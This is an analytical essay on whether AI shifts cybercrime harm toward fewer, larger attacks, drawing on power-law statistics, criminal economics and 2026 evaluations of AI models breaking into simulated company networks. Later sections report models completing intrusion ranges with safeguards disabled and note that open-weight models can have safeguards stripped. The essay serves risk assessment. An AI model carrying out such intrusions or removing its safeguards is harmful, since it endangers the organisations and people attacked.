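# Will AI Shift Criminal Harm from Many Small Attacks to a Few Large Ones?

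## What a shift from small to large attacks would mean

The size distribution of criminal attacks describes how often attacks of each size occur. Attacks over computer networks vary enormously in size. A fraudulent message may cost one person a few hundred dollars, while a break-in at a company that handles other companies' data may cost thousands of organisations money at once. Criminals divide their effort between small and large attacks according to how much labour and skill each requires. AI systems change those requirements because they can write convincing messages, search software for flaws and carry out long technical tasks. The question is whether this change shifts criminal harm from many small attacks to a few very large ones.

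Phishing is sending messages that appear to come from a trusted sender in order to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, running commands and sending messages with little human direction.

Nearly all the usable records concern for-profit crime committed over computer networks. Extending a finding from them to sabotage or terrorism requires a separate argument, because those attackers don't need to make money.

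### Event, loss and gain

An *event* is one attack, or one campaign with a common cause, and it counts once however many victims it has. *Loss* is the harm an event does to its victims and to third parties, given in money where an estimate exists. *Gain* is what the attacker gets, which is usually far less than the loss.

Suppose a ransomware gang locks the computers of a hospital chain. The chain pays $2 million for the key and loses another $60 million to cancelled operations and rebuilding its systems. The gang gains $2 million, and the chain loses $62 million. If the chain refuses to pay and restores its files from backups, the gang gains nothing, but the chain may lose almost as much. Criminals choose targets for the gain, while everyone else cares about the loss, so large losses can become more common even if criminals' goals stay the same.

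Loss is hard to observe, so researchers use things they can count instead. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, measured each data theft by the number of personal records stolen. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, counted the organisations that filed insurance claims. They did not use the insurers' payments because a policy pays nothing for losses below its deductible or above its limit, so payments don't show the full size of the largest losses.

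The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit that tallies public breach notices, counts the people whose data a breach exposed. That count can be high even when a breach causes no harm. Its *Q3 2024 Data Breach Analysis* (2024) lists a breach at the telecom company AT&T that affected 110 million people and a leak at the data broker MC2 Data that affected 100 million. The two counts are similar, but MC2 Data had left a database open through a configuration mistake, and there is no evidence that any criminal copied it.

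The unit used to measure attacks can determine whether they appear to be growing or shrinking. A supply-chain attack hits one company and, through it, the organisations it serves. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2023 Annual Data Breach Report* (2024) counted 242 of these attacks, affecting 2,769 organisations and 54 million people, or about 11 organisations and 225,000 people per attack. The center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) counted 79 in the first half of 2025, affecting 690 organisations and 78 million people, or about 9 organisations and 990,000 people per attack. The average number of organisations affected per attack therefore fell slightly, while the average number of people affected more than quadrupled.

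### Three claims inside one sentence

"Crime is shifting from small attacks to large ones" can mean any of these:

- there are fewer attacks, and each does more damage
- a larger share of the total loss comes from the largest events (this share is the *concentration* of loss)
- the largest events become bigger, or happen more often

People who hold one of them tend to assume the others, but simple arithmetic shows that they are distinct. The example starts with a year in which 1,000 attacks cost $10,000 each and one attack costs $10 million, and compares it with two possible later years.

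| | First year | Later year A | Later year B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of $10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Attacks of $10 million | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total loss | $20 million | $150 million | $300 million |
| Share of loss in the large attacks | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Median loss per attack | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Mean loss per attack | about $20,000 | about $30,000 | about $15,000 |

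In year A, small attacks are five times as frequent, and a police force that counts cases would correctly report a large rise in petty crime. Concentration has also risen from half to two thirds, and $10 million attacks are ten times as frequent. The other two claims are therefore true of that year, but "fewer but larger" is false, because attacks of both sizes are more frequent and the large ones are no bigger.

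Year B has the same ten large attacks, so the extremes have worsened just as much, but small attacks have grown even faster and concentration has dropped to a third. Concentration could also fall while attacks become fewer and larger, as it would in a year with 500 attacks of $40,000 and one of $10 million.

The last two rows of the table show why a claim about "the average attack" is not very informative. The *median* is the size of the middle event when all events are ordered by size, and the *mean* is the total loss divided by the number of events. The median is $10,000 in all three years because the typical attack doesn't change, while the mean rises or falls with the balance between small and large attacks. Real losses are similarly skewed. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), a statistical analysis of a database of 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, found a mean loss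 above the median in every category of cyber risk.

Between 2022 and 2023, data compromises in the United States became more frequent but less concentrated in a few large breaches, at least as measured by the number of people affected. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center, compromises rose from 1,801 to a record 3,205, while the number of people affected fell from 425 million to 353 million. Most of these compromises were cyberattacks, though the count also includes accidents. Three breaches accounted for more than half of the people affected in 2022, while the five largest accounted for about a third in 2023.

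The organisation attributes the fall in victims to criminals now preferring targeted fraud to mass theft. That may be right, but the totals are weak evidence for it, because the fall mostly reflects the three largest breaches in each year. Without those breaches, the number of people affected rose from under 213 million to about 260 million.

### Power laws and the tail exponent

Attacks come in a whole range of sizes. A range that includes very large events is usually described with a *power law*, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x falls as x to the power minus a, where a is the *tail exponent*. A smaller a means a heavier tail, with more very large events for each ordinary one. Events above size 10x are about 32 times rarer than events above size x when a = 1.5, but only about 16 times rarer when a = 1.2.

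From a one can work out how much of the total the largest events hold. Let the smallest event cost $10,000 and let a = 1.5. One event in 100 then exceeds about $215,000. Under a power law the average event above any threshold is a/(a − 1) times the threshold, here three times, so that top event costs $646,000 on average. The same rule makes the mean of all events three times $10,000. A hundred events therefore cost $3 million on average, and the top one brings in 22% of it. The general formula, which Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives for the distribution of wealth, makes the share of the top fraction P equal to P to the power (a − 1)/a. (Newman's own exponent is a + 1, a frequent source of confusion when people compare published figures.)

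| Tail exponent a | Median | Mean | Share of total loss in the top 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | $16,000 | $30,000 | 22% |
| 1.2 | $18,000 | $60,000 | 46% |
| 1.1 | $19,000 | $110,000 | 66% |
| 1 | $20,000 | no finite value | no stable value |

A fall in a from 1.5 to 1.2 would double the mean loss and more than double the top 1%'s share of total losses. The median victim would lose about $2,000 more, so the change would be hard to notice from ordinary cases alone.

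The mean is finite only if a is greater than 1. To see why, sort events into bands by size, such as $10,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and so on, so that events in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below. If a = 1.5, they are also about 32 times rarer, so each band adds about a third as much to the total as the one below it, and the total stays finite. If a = 1, they are exactly ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount. Because there is no highest band, the total grows without limit and the mean is infinite. If a is below 1, the mean is also infinite, and each band adds more than the one below it.

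An attack can't cost more than the world has to lose, so losses have a cap and their mean is finite, but its value depends on the cap. For a = 0.7, close to what Maillart and Sornette estimated for stolen records, moving the cap from $1 billion to $1 trillion raises the mean loss from about $0.7 million to about $5.8 million. Past events provide little evidence of where the cap lies. Newman makes the related point that any finite set of data has a finite average. With so heavy a tail, that average is a poor guide to the average of the next set.

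The extremes can also worsen just because there are more attacks, and so more chances for a rare large one. Newman shows that under a power law, the expected maximum grows as the number of events to the power 1/a. If AI helped criminals carry out ten times as many attacks and changed nothing else, then with a = 1.5, the largest attack of the year would on average be about 4.6 times as big as before. The underlying share of loss from the top 1% of attacks would not change.

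The number of harmful events has changed before without a change in the mix of sizes. Maillart and Sornette examined 956 data losses, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. The rate of events grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the relative frequency of large and small losses stayed the same over the whole period, within statistical error. They could therefore treat the number of events and the size of each event separately. Uplift, the change in an attacker's results due to AI, could affect either one, but only a change in the relative frequency of sizes would be a shift from small to large attacks.

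Measuring concentration directly from recorded attacks tends to understate it, and the error shrinks very slowly as more attacks are recorded. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated samples from a power law with exponent a = 1.1, where the top 1% truly holds 66% of the total. The measured top share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000 events, 49% in samples of 10,000, and still only 61% in samples of 100 million. A huge event adds to both the top group's loss and the total, so the measured share rises by less and less as the event grows and can never pass 100%. Samples that contain a giant event therefore don't make up for those that lack one, and averaging many samples of the same size still gives too low a share. If recorded attacks rose from 1,000 to 10,000, measured concentration would climb by about eight points on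 average with no change in criminal behaviour, which Taleb and Douady call an "illusion of structural changes in concentration". The measured share also typically varied by chance by 16 points either way between samples of 1,000. They recommend estimating the exponent first and calculating the top share from it.

Missing data can have the opposite effect, because a record that omits small events overstates the share of large ones. Maillart and Sornette noted that criminals had infected millions of home computers, each a potential small theft, and that the most complete database of the time included hardly any such thefts. A record with this gap would also not show a surge in small attacks if AI caused one.

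The power law is also an approximation. It usually holds only above some minimum size, and Newman warns that other lopsided distributions can look much like it. This matters less for the question of a shift, because the same mistakes are easy to make with any heavy-tailed distribution.

### One attack or thousands?

All of this assumes a definition of what counts as one attack. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used a single flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring large files, to steal data from organisations around the world. Many of those organisations had never used MOVEit themselves, but one of their suppliers had. A researcher at the security firm Censys told TechTarget that one MOVEit installation could hold data for tens or hundreds of other organisations.

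Record-keepers disagree about how many attacks the MOVEit breach involved. Henderson and colleagues count it as one event. They used an AI model to separate insurance claims for one-off losses from those with a shared cause, and grouped more than 5,000 shared-cause claims into about 150 events. The Identity Theft Resource Center counts one attack for each company that lost control of data, and includes that company's customers in it. On that basis, its *Q3 2023 Data Breach Analysis* (2023) traced compromises at 1,321 organisations, many of them MOVEit cases, to attacks on 87. *VERIS Actions*, the chapter on attack methods in the telecom company Verizon's yearly study of breaches, identified 1,567 separate breach notifications related to MOVEit. It also cites American government reports that Cl0p had compromised more than 8,000 organisations through a handful of such flaws.

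Counting victims instead of attacks is also ambiguous. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, described a university system that did not use MOVEit directly but whose data leaked six times, through six different vendors, so it could be counted as one victim or six.

Whether a campaign against many victims counts as one attack or many can reverse the conclusion about whether harm has shifted to large attacks. For example, one year might have 4,000 separate break-ins that cost $100,000 each. The next year might have 3,000 such break-ins, plus a gang that uses one software flaw to rob 2,000 organisations of $100,000 each. The gang's robberies are a single $200 million attack if counted together, but 2,000 small attacks if counted by victim.

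| | Each victim counts as an attack | Each common cause counts as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 4,000 attacks | 4,000 attacks |
| Second year | 5,000 attacks | 3,001 attacks |
| Change | up 25% | down 25% |
| Largest attack's share of loss, second year | 0.02% | 40% |

Two analysts with the same facts could reach opposite conclusions about whether attacks are getting larger. One who counts each victim as a separate attack would see more attacks, all of the same modest size, while one who groups victims by common cause would see fewer attacks, one of them very large.

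Published statistics already show the effect. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* reported a 180% rise in breaches that began with the exploitation of a software flaw. David Hylender, who manages the report, told TechTarget that the number was "skewed by MoveIt", though he thought the trend was also real. The Identity Theft Resource Center's annual report for 2023 found that since 2018 the number of organisations that attackers hit directly in supply-chain attacks had grown relatively slowly, while the number of organisations affected had grown by more than 2,600%.

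Police statistics in England and Wales count attacks in yet another way. Under the rules of the interior ministry, the Home Office (2023), police record one crime for each "specific intended victim" of malicious software. If a man emails a virus to twelve people, police record twelve crimes (attempts, for the machines whose antivirus software stops it). If a sacked employee sends one to everybody at her old company, police record one crime, because the company is the intended victim. If she sends it to three executives and it spreads to all the same computers, they record three. Someone who catches a virus that is loose on the internet has not suffered a recordable crime. It is not obvious how these rules would apply to the victims of MOVEit. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*, from April 2025, reported that the police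 and the Home Office knew the counting rules were too complex and no longer fit for purpose.

Each of these units suits some purpose. Police need to know how many people want help, and a regulator needs to know how many firms must notify their customers. For measuring how harm is distributed over attacks, the common cause is the better unit, because losses that share a cause arrive together and a single repair could have prevented them all. Counting them as thousands of separate losses would hide a large attack.

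Counting by event means that a phishing campaign that takes $500 each from 20,000 people is one event of $10 million, although no victim would call it a large attack. "Small" can mean small per victim or small per event, and AI could move the two in different directions. Automation also makes it harder to decide what counts as one event. If one operator's AI agents break into 500 companies through the same flaw, that is one event. If each break-in needs its own route and could have failed on its own, there are 500 events, even though one person ordered them all. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the attackers got in, which victims increasingly leave out of their breach notices. The Identity Theft Resource Center found more than 1,400 public notices in 2023 that gave no method of attack, about twice as many as the year before.

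## How a criminal chooses between many victims and a few valuable ones

How harm is divided between small and large attacks depends first on whom criminals choose to attack. The standard economic account of that choice comes from Becker (1974; first published in 1968). *Crime and Punishment* assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (how much the person values the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances) is greater than that of spending the same time and resources on any other activity. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

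If the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum f, the expected utility of an offence is

p × U(gain − f) + (1 − p) × U(gain)

where U measures how much the offender values a given income. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this comes to the gain minus p × f. A theft of $10,000 with a 5% chance of a punishment as bad as losing $100,000 is then worth $5,000, and a thief who could make $6,000 in the same time by other means leaves it alone.

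A criminal with limited time attacks the targets that pay best and ignores others that would also pay. Better methods for attacking large companies can therefore reduce the number of attacks on individuals, even if individuals are as easy to rob as before.

Attitudes to risk also matter, because an attack on a large target usually offers a small chance of a large gain. Experienced judges tend to believe that raising the chance of conviction deters crime more than raising the punishment by the same proportion. Becker showed that in his model this is true only of offenders who like risk, and he cited statistics on seven serious crimes in the American states that were consistent with the judges' belief. Those crimes included burglary and car theft but no computer crime, so the statistics are only a hint that online criminals prefer a small chance of a large gain.

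A thief may run less risk of punishment by stealing small amounts from many people. Investigators have to work on each case separately, and Becker cites an estimate that American police and courts spent about $500 per reported offence on serious crimes in 1965. If a thief takes $200 from each of a thousand people, each theft may be too small to justify spending that much, but stealing the same total from one company would justify it.

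### Reach, yield and value

Over a computer network, one offender can try to rob millions of people at once. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares this with attacking a few people individually. Herley calls an attack *scalable* if its cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked, as with a phishing email sent to millions. A *targeted* attack needs separate effort for each victim, so its cost doubles when the number of targets doubles.

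In both cases, the reward is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the *yield* (the fraction of them who fall for the attack) and V is the average value that the attacker takes from each victim. With the same budget, a targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, and does as well as a mass attacker only if

(Y targeted / Y mass) × (V targeted / V mass) ≥ N mass / N targeted

In words, the advantage in yield times the advantage in value must be at least as large as the disadvantage in reach.

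Herley took his numbers from a real spam campaign. In CCIED's *Spamalytics* project, American computer scientists infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in its emails to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites. About 350 million emails for an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, or one per 12.5 million emails. Those purchases would have brought in about $2,800.

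If the spammer just broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. At the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that buys 386 hours of work. A targeted attacker who spends an hour on each person would therefore reach 386 people, while the spammer reaches about 907,000 times as many. If software such as a language model could do the hour's work for seven cents, the targeted attacker could reach 40,000 people for $2,800, and the spammer would reach 8,750 times as many.

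A targeted attack that works on one person in 100 has 125,000 times the yield of the pharmacy spam. At $7.25 per target, it must still take $725 from each victim to match the spammer's return, about seven times the spammer's $100. At seven cents per target, $7 is enough. Both amounts are the cost per target divided by the success rate, because the spammer only breaks even and the attacker only has to do the same. To match a campaign that earned ten times what it cost, a targeted attacker would need ten times as much from each victim.

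Targeted attacks can easily outperform pharmacy spam because almost nobody responds to it. Against a mass attack that works reasonably well, a higher success rate won't make up for reaching far fewer people. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for emails tailored to them. Tailoring made the emails 4.5 times as successful, which hardly helps an attacker who reaches 100,000 times fewer people.

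Mass attacks also reduce the value of what criminals steal. Once many criminals can steal bank passwords automatically, passwords become plentiful and cheap, while an hour of work on one victim costs as much as before. Herley compares an attacker who targets individuals to a corner shop competing with a chain. Such an attacker can escape this competition by specialising in victims worth far more than average.

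Mass attackers can't profitably spend much on each message. The pharmacy spam earned $0.000008 per email. If personal details made the emails 4.5 times as effective, adding them would pay only if it cost less than $0.00003 per email, so the work would have to be fully automatic.

### Concentrated and visible value

A targeted attacker can find victims worth far more than average only if some people have much more to steal than others and the attacker can tell who they are. Herley calls these conditions concentration and visibility. If either is missing, the attacker can do no better than pick people at random.

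Wealth is certainly concentrated, though perhaps less than Herley thought. He put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at 1.8%. If wealth follows a power law, that share implies a tail exponent of about 1.02, an extremely heavy tail. With an exponent of 1.5, about 19% of people would be above average. His argument depends only on most people having below-average wealth, which is true in both cases.

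How concentrated value is among victims also determines what attackers do when targeting becomes cheaper. Suppose victims' value follows a power law with exponent 1.5, and a targeted attacker can rank all 350 million recipients of the spam by value and start from the top. The most valuable fraction P of recipients are worth on average P to the power −1/1.5 times the population average.

| Cost per target | People reached for $2,800 | Spammer's lead in reach | Average value of those people, relative to everyone | Advantage in yield still needed |
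|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | 386 | 907,000 times | 9,400 times | 97 times |
| $0.07 | 40,000 | 8,750 times | 425 times | 21 times |

Cost per target falls about a hundredfold, but the yield advantage the attacker still needs falls only about fivefold, because each extra target is worth less than the ones before. The attacker also moves from people worth 9,400 times the average to people worth 425 times as much as the average. Cheaper targeting alone therefore spreads targeted attacks to less valuable victims.

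Real attackers can't rank people this well. Wealth is sometimes visible, but a target is worth only as much as the attacker can take and keep. The world's richest people are well known, as Herley points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), yet attacking them is no sure way to get rich. If an attacker steals a banking password but can't permanently move money out of the account, the attack has failed.

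### Finding the victims who pay

The 2012 paper gives a model of how attackers pick targets when they can't see who will pay. Among N people, a fraction d (the *density*) are viable, meaning that an attack on any of them brings a net gain G. An attack on anyone else loses its cost, C. The attacker gives each person a score based on visible signs such as job or address, and attacks everyone above a chosen score. The *true positive rate*, tp, is the fraction of viable people whom the attacker attacks, and the *false positive rate*, fp, is the fraction of all other people whom the attacker attacks in vain. The expected profit is

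N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C)

With a higher cut-off score, a criminal wastes fewer attacks but misses more viable people. Attacking everybody is profitable only if d, the share of people who are viable, is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the profit from a successful attack and C is the cost of an attempt. For example, if one person in 100 is viable, G has to be more than 99 times C.

Suppose an attacker can target a million people, and each attempt costs $100 and yields $1,000 if the person is viable, for a net gain of $900. If one viable and one non-viable person are picked at random, the attacker's scores rank the viable one higher 90% of the time. The table below gives the results when the attacker chooses the most profitable cut-off score. The first two rows use rates that Herley calculated, and the other two apply his model to cheaper attacks and to better selection.

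| | Viable people attacked | Wasted attacks | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 10 is viable | 81,800 | 163,800 | $57 million |
| One in 100 is viable | 3,400 | 12,900 | $1.8 million |
| One in 100, and an attempt costs $10 | 8,200 | 180,000 | $6.3 million |
| One in 100, and the scores are right 99% of the time | 8,200 | 8,700 | $6.5 million |

When viable people become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls 24-fold, because the attacker has to be much choosier. Cheaper attempts and better selection each raise the number of victims to about 8,200 and bring similar profits. With cheaper attempts, the attacker attacks 188,000 people to find those victims, compared with only 17,000 with better selection. AI might help criminals in either way, but the number of attempted attacks would rise far more if it made attempts cheaper.

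Targets worth millions are hard to pick out because they are rare. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives the example of an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed when only one target in 10,000 is viable. The attacker must find signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. Attackers need many past successes to learn which signs those are, and those who hunt rare targets have few.

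An attacker who relies on rare successes can also run out of money before the first one. If an attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, someone who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of spending it all without a success, according to the 2012 paper. After 500 failures, the attacker can't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. Attackers with small budgets therefore tend to avoid attacks that rarely succeed, even when the average profit is high.

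Some scammers get victims to select themselves. In the "Nigerian" scam, an email promises a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa. The scammer can send it to many people at almost no cost, but then has to spend a lot of time on each person who replies. The story is so absurd that sceptical people don't reply. Herley argues that this helps the scammer, because those who do reply are more likely to send money.

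The difficulty of finding viable victims also protects people who take few precautions. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm even though many ignore basic security advice. One example is a person who has $100 in a bank account and uses her dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1% of users choose such a password, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of users, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account per million people tried. If 100 attackers try the same trick, they get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each attacker's expected gain is $0.000001 per person tried.

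An attack that would work on a few careless people may never happen, because the attacker has to cover the cost of trying everyone and most people are careful. The careless lose some of this protection when it becomes cheaper to search for weak victims, even if nobody's security gets worse.

*Small World*, a paper on attackers who pursue the same victims, found that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and that this loss grows as viable victims become rarer. If AI drew more criminals to the same few rich targets, some of them might do better by returning to smaller victims.

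### Turning access into money

An attacker who has broken in still has to turn stolen passwords or files into money, a step known as *cash-out*. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so criminals who empty bank accounts often rely on money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before banks start to reverse the transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, not stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. This would explain reports that stolen bank logins sold for less than a cent per dollar in the account.

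Suppose a gang has passwords for 10,000 accounts but only enough money mules to empty 50 of them. An AI system that picks out the 50 accounts with the most money would increase the gang's income immediately, while one that steals ten times as many passwords would increase it only if the new accounts were richer. A shortage of mules therefore pushes criminals towards richer victims, as long as each mule can handle a larger sum.

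Other stolen assets were also hard to turn into money when Herley wrote. Hijacked home computers in rich countries sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, and the owners of a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned only $2.7 million from it. Ransomware has since made it easier to turn an attack into money. Victims who pay in cryptocurrency send the money themselves, and no bank can reverse the payment. The gang still has to negotiate with each victim and launder the proceeds.

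Limits on cashing out don't restrain attackers who don't want money. Someone who just wants to destroy files or embarrass a company often needs only to get in.

### Why cheaper attacks can favour either kind of target

Cheaper attacks make both small and large targets more attractive. An example with two targets shows that this can shift crime toward either kind. In the table, "value" is the attacker's gain from a successful attack, not the victim's loss.

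| | Small target | Large target |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | 0.1% |
| Expected gain per attempt | $50 | $5,000 |
| Cost of an attempt | $100 | $20,000 |
| Expected profit per attempt | −$50 | −$15,000 |

At these costs, neither target is worth attacking. If both costs fall tenfold, to $10 and $2,000, both targets become profitable, with an expected profit per attempt of $40 on the small one and $3,000 on the large one. A criminal with unlimited money, time and helpers would attack both, but real criminals run short of something, and the better target depends on what that is.

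| What is scarce (after both costs fall tenfold) | Small target | Large target | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack effort: profit per dollar spent | $4 | $1.50 | small |
| Cash-out operations: profit per successful attack | $800 | $3 million | large |
| Laundering capacity: profit per dollar stolen | $0.80 | $0.60 | small |

A hypothetical gang has $1 million to spend on attacks and no trouble cashing out. It can make 100,000 attempts on small targets, rob about 5,000 of them and make a $4 million profit. If it spends the money on large targets instead, it can make 500 attempts. Its average profit is then $1.5 million, but there is a 61% chance that every attempt fails and it loses the whole $1 million.

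By contrast, a gang that can make any number of attempts but only ten cash-outs a year earns more from large thefts. It would make a profit of $8,000 from ten small thefts and $30 million from ten large ones.

This advantage depends on cashing out $5 million as easily as $1,000. If the gang's launderers can handle only a certain amount of money, the small target is again slightly better, because each dollar stolen from it costs 20 cents in attack effort, against 40 cents for the large one. A limit on cashing out can therefore favour either target, depending on whether it caps the number of thefts or the amount of money.

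Expected punishment adds to the cost of each attempt. If a conviction is as bad as losing $300,000, a 1% chance of it per attempt cancels the $3,000 profit on the large target. A chance of one in 7,500 cancels the $40 profit on the small target, so small attacks are worthwhile only while the chance of conviction per attempt stays below that.

AI might instead raise the success rate against well-defended targets without making attacks cheaper. If the chance of success against the large target rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected profit becomes $30,000 per attempt at the original costs. The criminal still loses an expected $50 on each attempt against the small target, so only the large one is worth attacking.

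Both changes could also happen together, and then a modest difference in success rates determines which target is better. After the tenfold fall in costs, attacking the small target earns more per dollar spent only if the chance of success against the large one is below 0.2%, twice its original level. At 1%, the large target is better on all three measures.

A fall in the cost of attacks could shift crime towards either small or large victims, depending on what limits each gang. The same AI tool could lead a gang that is short of labour to rob more individuals, and a gang that can carry out only a few cash-outs to attack large companies.

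## The argument that AI puts large targets within reach

The case for a shift towards large targets starts from what used to protect them. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks on the most valuable targets took rare skill and a lot of time, so few criminals tried them.
2. AI supplies both cheaply.
3. The defenders of those targets do not improve as fast as the attackers.
4. Criminals can turn the proceeds of a very large attack into money they can spend.
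5. So criminals move up to larger targets.

By the end of 2026 there was strong evidence that AI supplies skill and time cheaply. The claims about defenders and cashing out are much less certain. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may hold only for some kinds of criminals.

### How far skill and time protected large targets

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that hacking was still hard for most people in 2025. RAND, the American research organisation that published the paper, had given novices and more technical people a set of hacking exercises. Participants had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Almost none of them solved the harder exercises, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

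Attacks on companies also require several kinds of skill. Garg and Dev (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* that better defences pushed criminals to organise and specialise. A ransomware campaign needs people to send phishing messages, write the malware and deal with victims, and it can fail if any of them does a bad job. If five specialists each do their part properly 80% of the time, the campaign succeeds 33% of the time. If software reliably took over three of the five jobs, the success rate would rise to 64%.

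Garg and Dev expect that AI will let gangs do more of this work themselves, and that a few large criminal organisations will eventually supply everyone else. That would concentrate the market for criminal tools but not necessarily the losses, because a dominant supplier could equip thousands of gangs that each rob small targets.

Many large organisations had weaker protection than the argument assumes. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These methods take little skill, but attackers lacked the time to search for such openings. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC),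 Britain's cybersecurity agency, warned in November that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years now takes minutes to find.

### What AI models can break into

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI models get into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI noted that real attacks of this kind take human experts many hours, days or weeks. It later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10.

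AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, took control of the research systems in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

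Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is about $11 an hour, not far above the $7.25 minimum wage Herley used to price a targeted attack. Unlike a human expert, the model can also run as hundreds of copies at once.

The test left out much of what a well-run company would have, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Zero Energy had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems responded to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections, and the systems lacked the newest security fixes. AISI had also disabled the safeguards meant to make public versions of the models refuse such work. In other ways the test was harder than a real attack, since real companies have old systems and staff who make mistakes.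 A human guide or a bigger budget might also have improved the models' results.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The largest gain was on the easy challenges, which fits poorly with the claim that AI mainly opens up the best-defended targets. However, a valuable company may run software that is easy to break into.

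Criminals may have to wait for a version without safeguards. Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. AISI estimated that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability in 2025. The gap has since narrowed, and the technology news site The Decoder reported that open models matched closed ones from four months earlier, although they were about seven months behind on the 32-step attack. A test run on such a network cost about $85 with one closed model and $1.19 with the cheapest open one.

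If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, then between March and June 2027 criminals could download a model similar to GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November 2026. AISI cautions that the past gap does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

Attackers can already use publicly available models against simpler targets. In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues repeated RAND's exercises with such models. The models solved each exercise in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The instructions they were given contained no meaningful security knowledge.

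Real attacks with AI have so far shown less skill than these tests. The NCSC reported a marked rise in such attacks across several sectors since September 2026, but found that none exploited a new weakness. Even so, some of the victims were large. In October, attackers used a publicly available AI tool against the European Commission. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll and other staff systems for more than ten days.

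### Whether defenders keep up

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's software can detect immediately whether a break-in worked, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a faulty patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it.

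Defenders do better at finding flaws in software before criminals exploit them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

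A fix protects only the organisations that install it. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind. Criminals would then have good reason to attack the laggards, which are not always the richest targets. Some large organisations are probably among them, because they depend on old technology. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites an NCSC assessment that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in such technology at scale by 2028.

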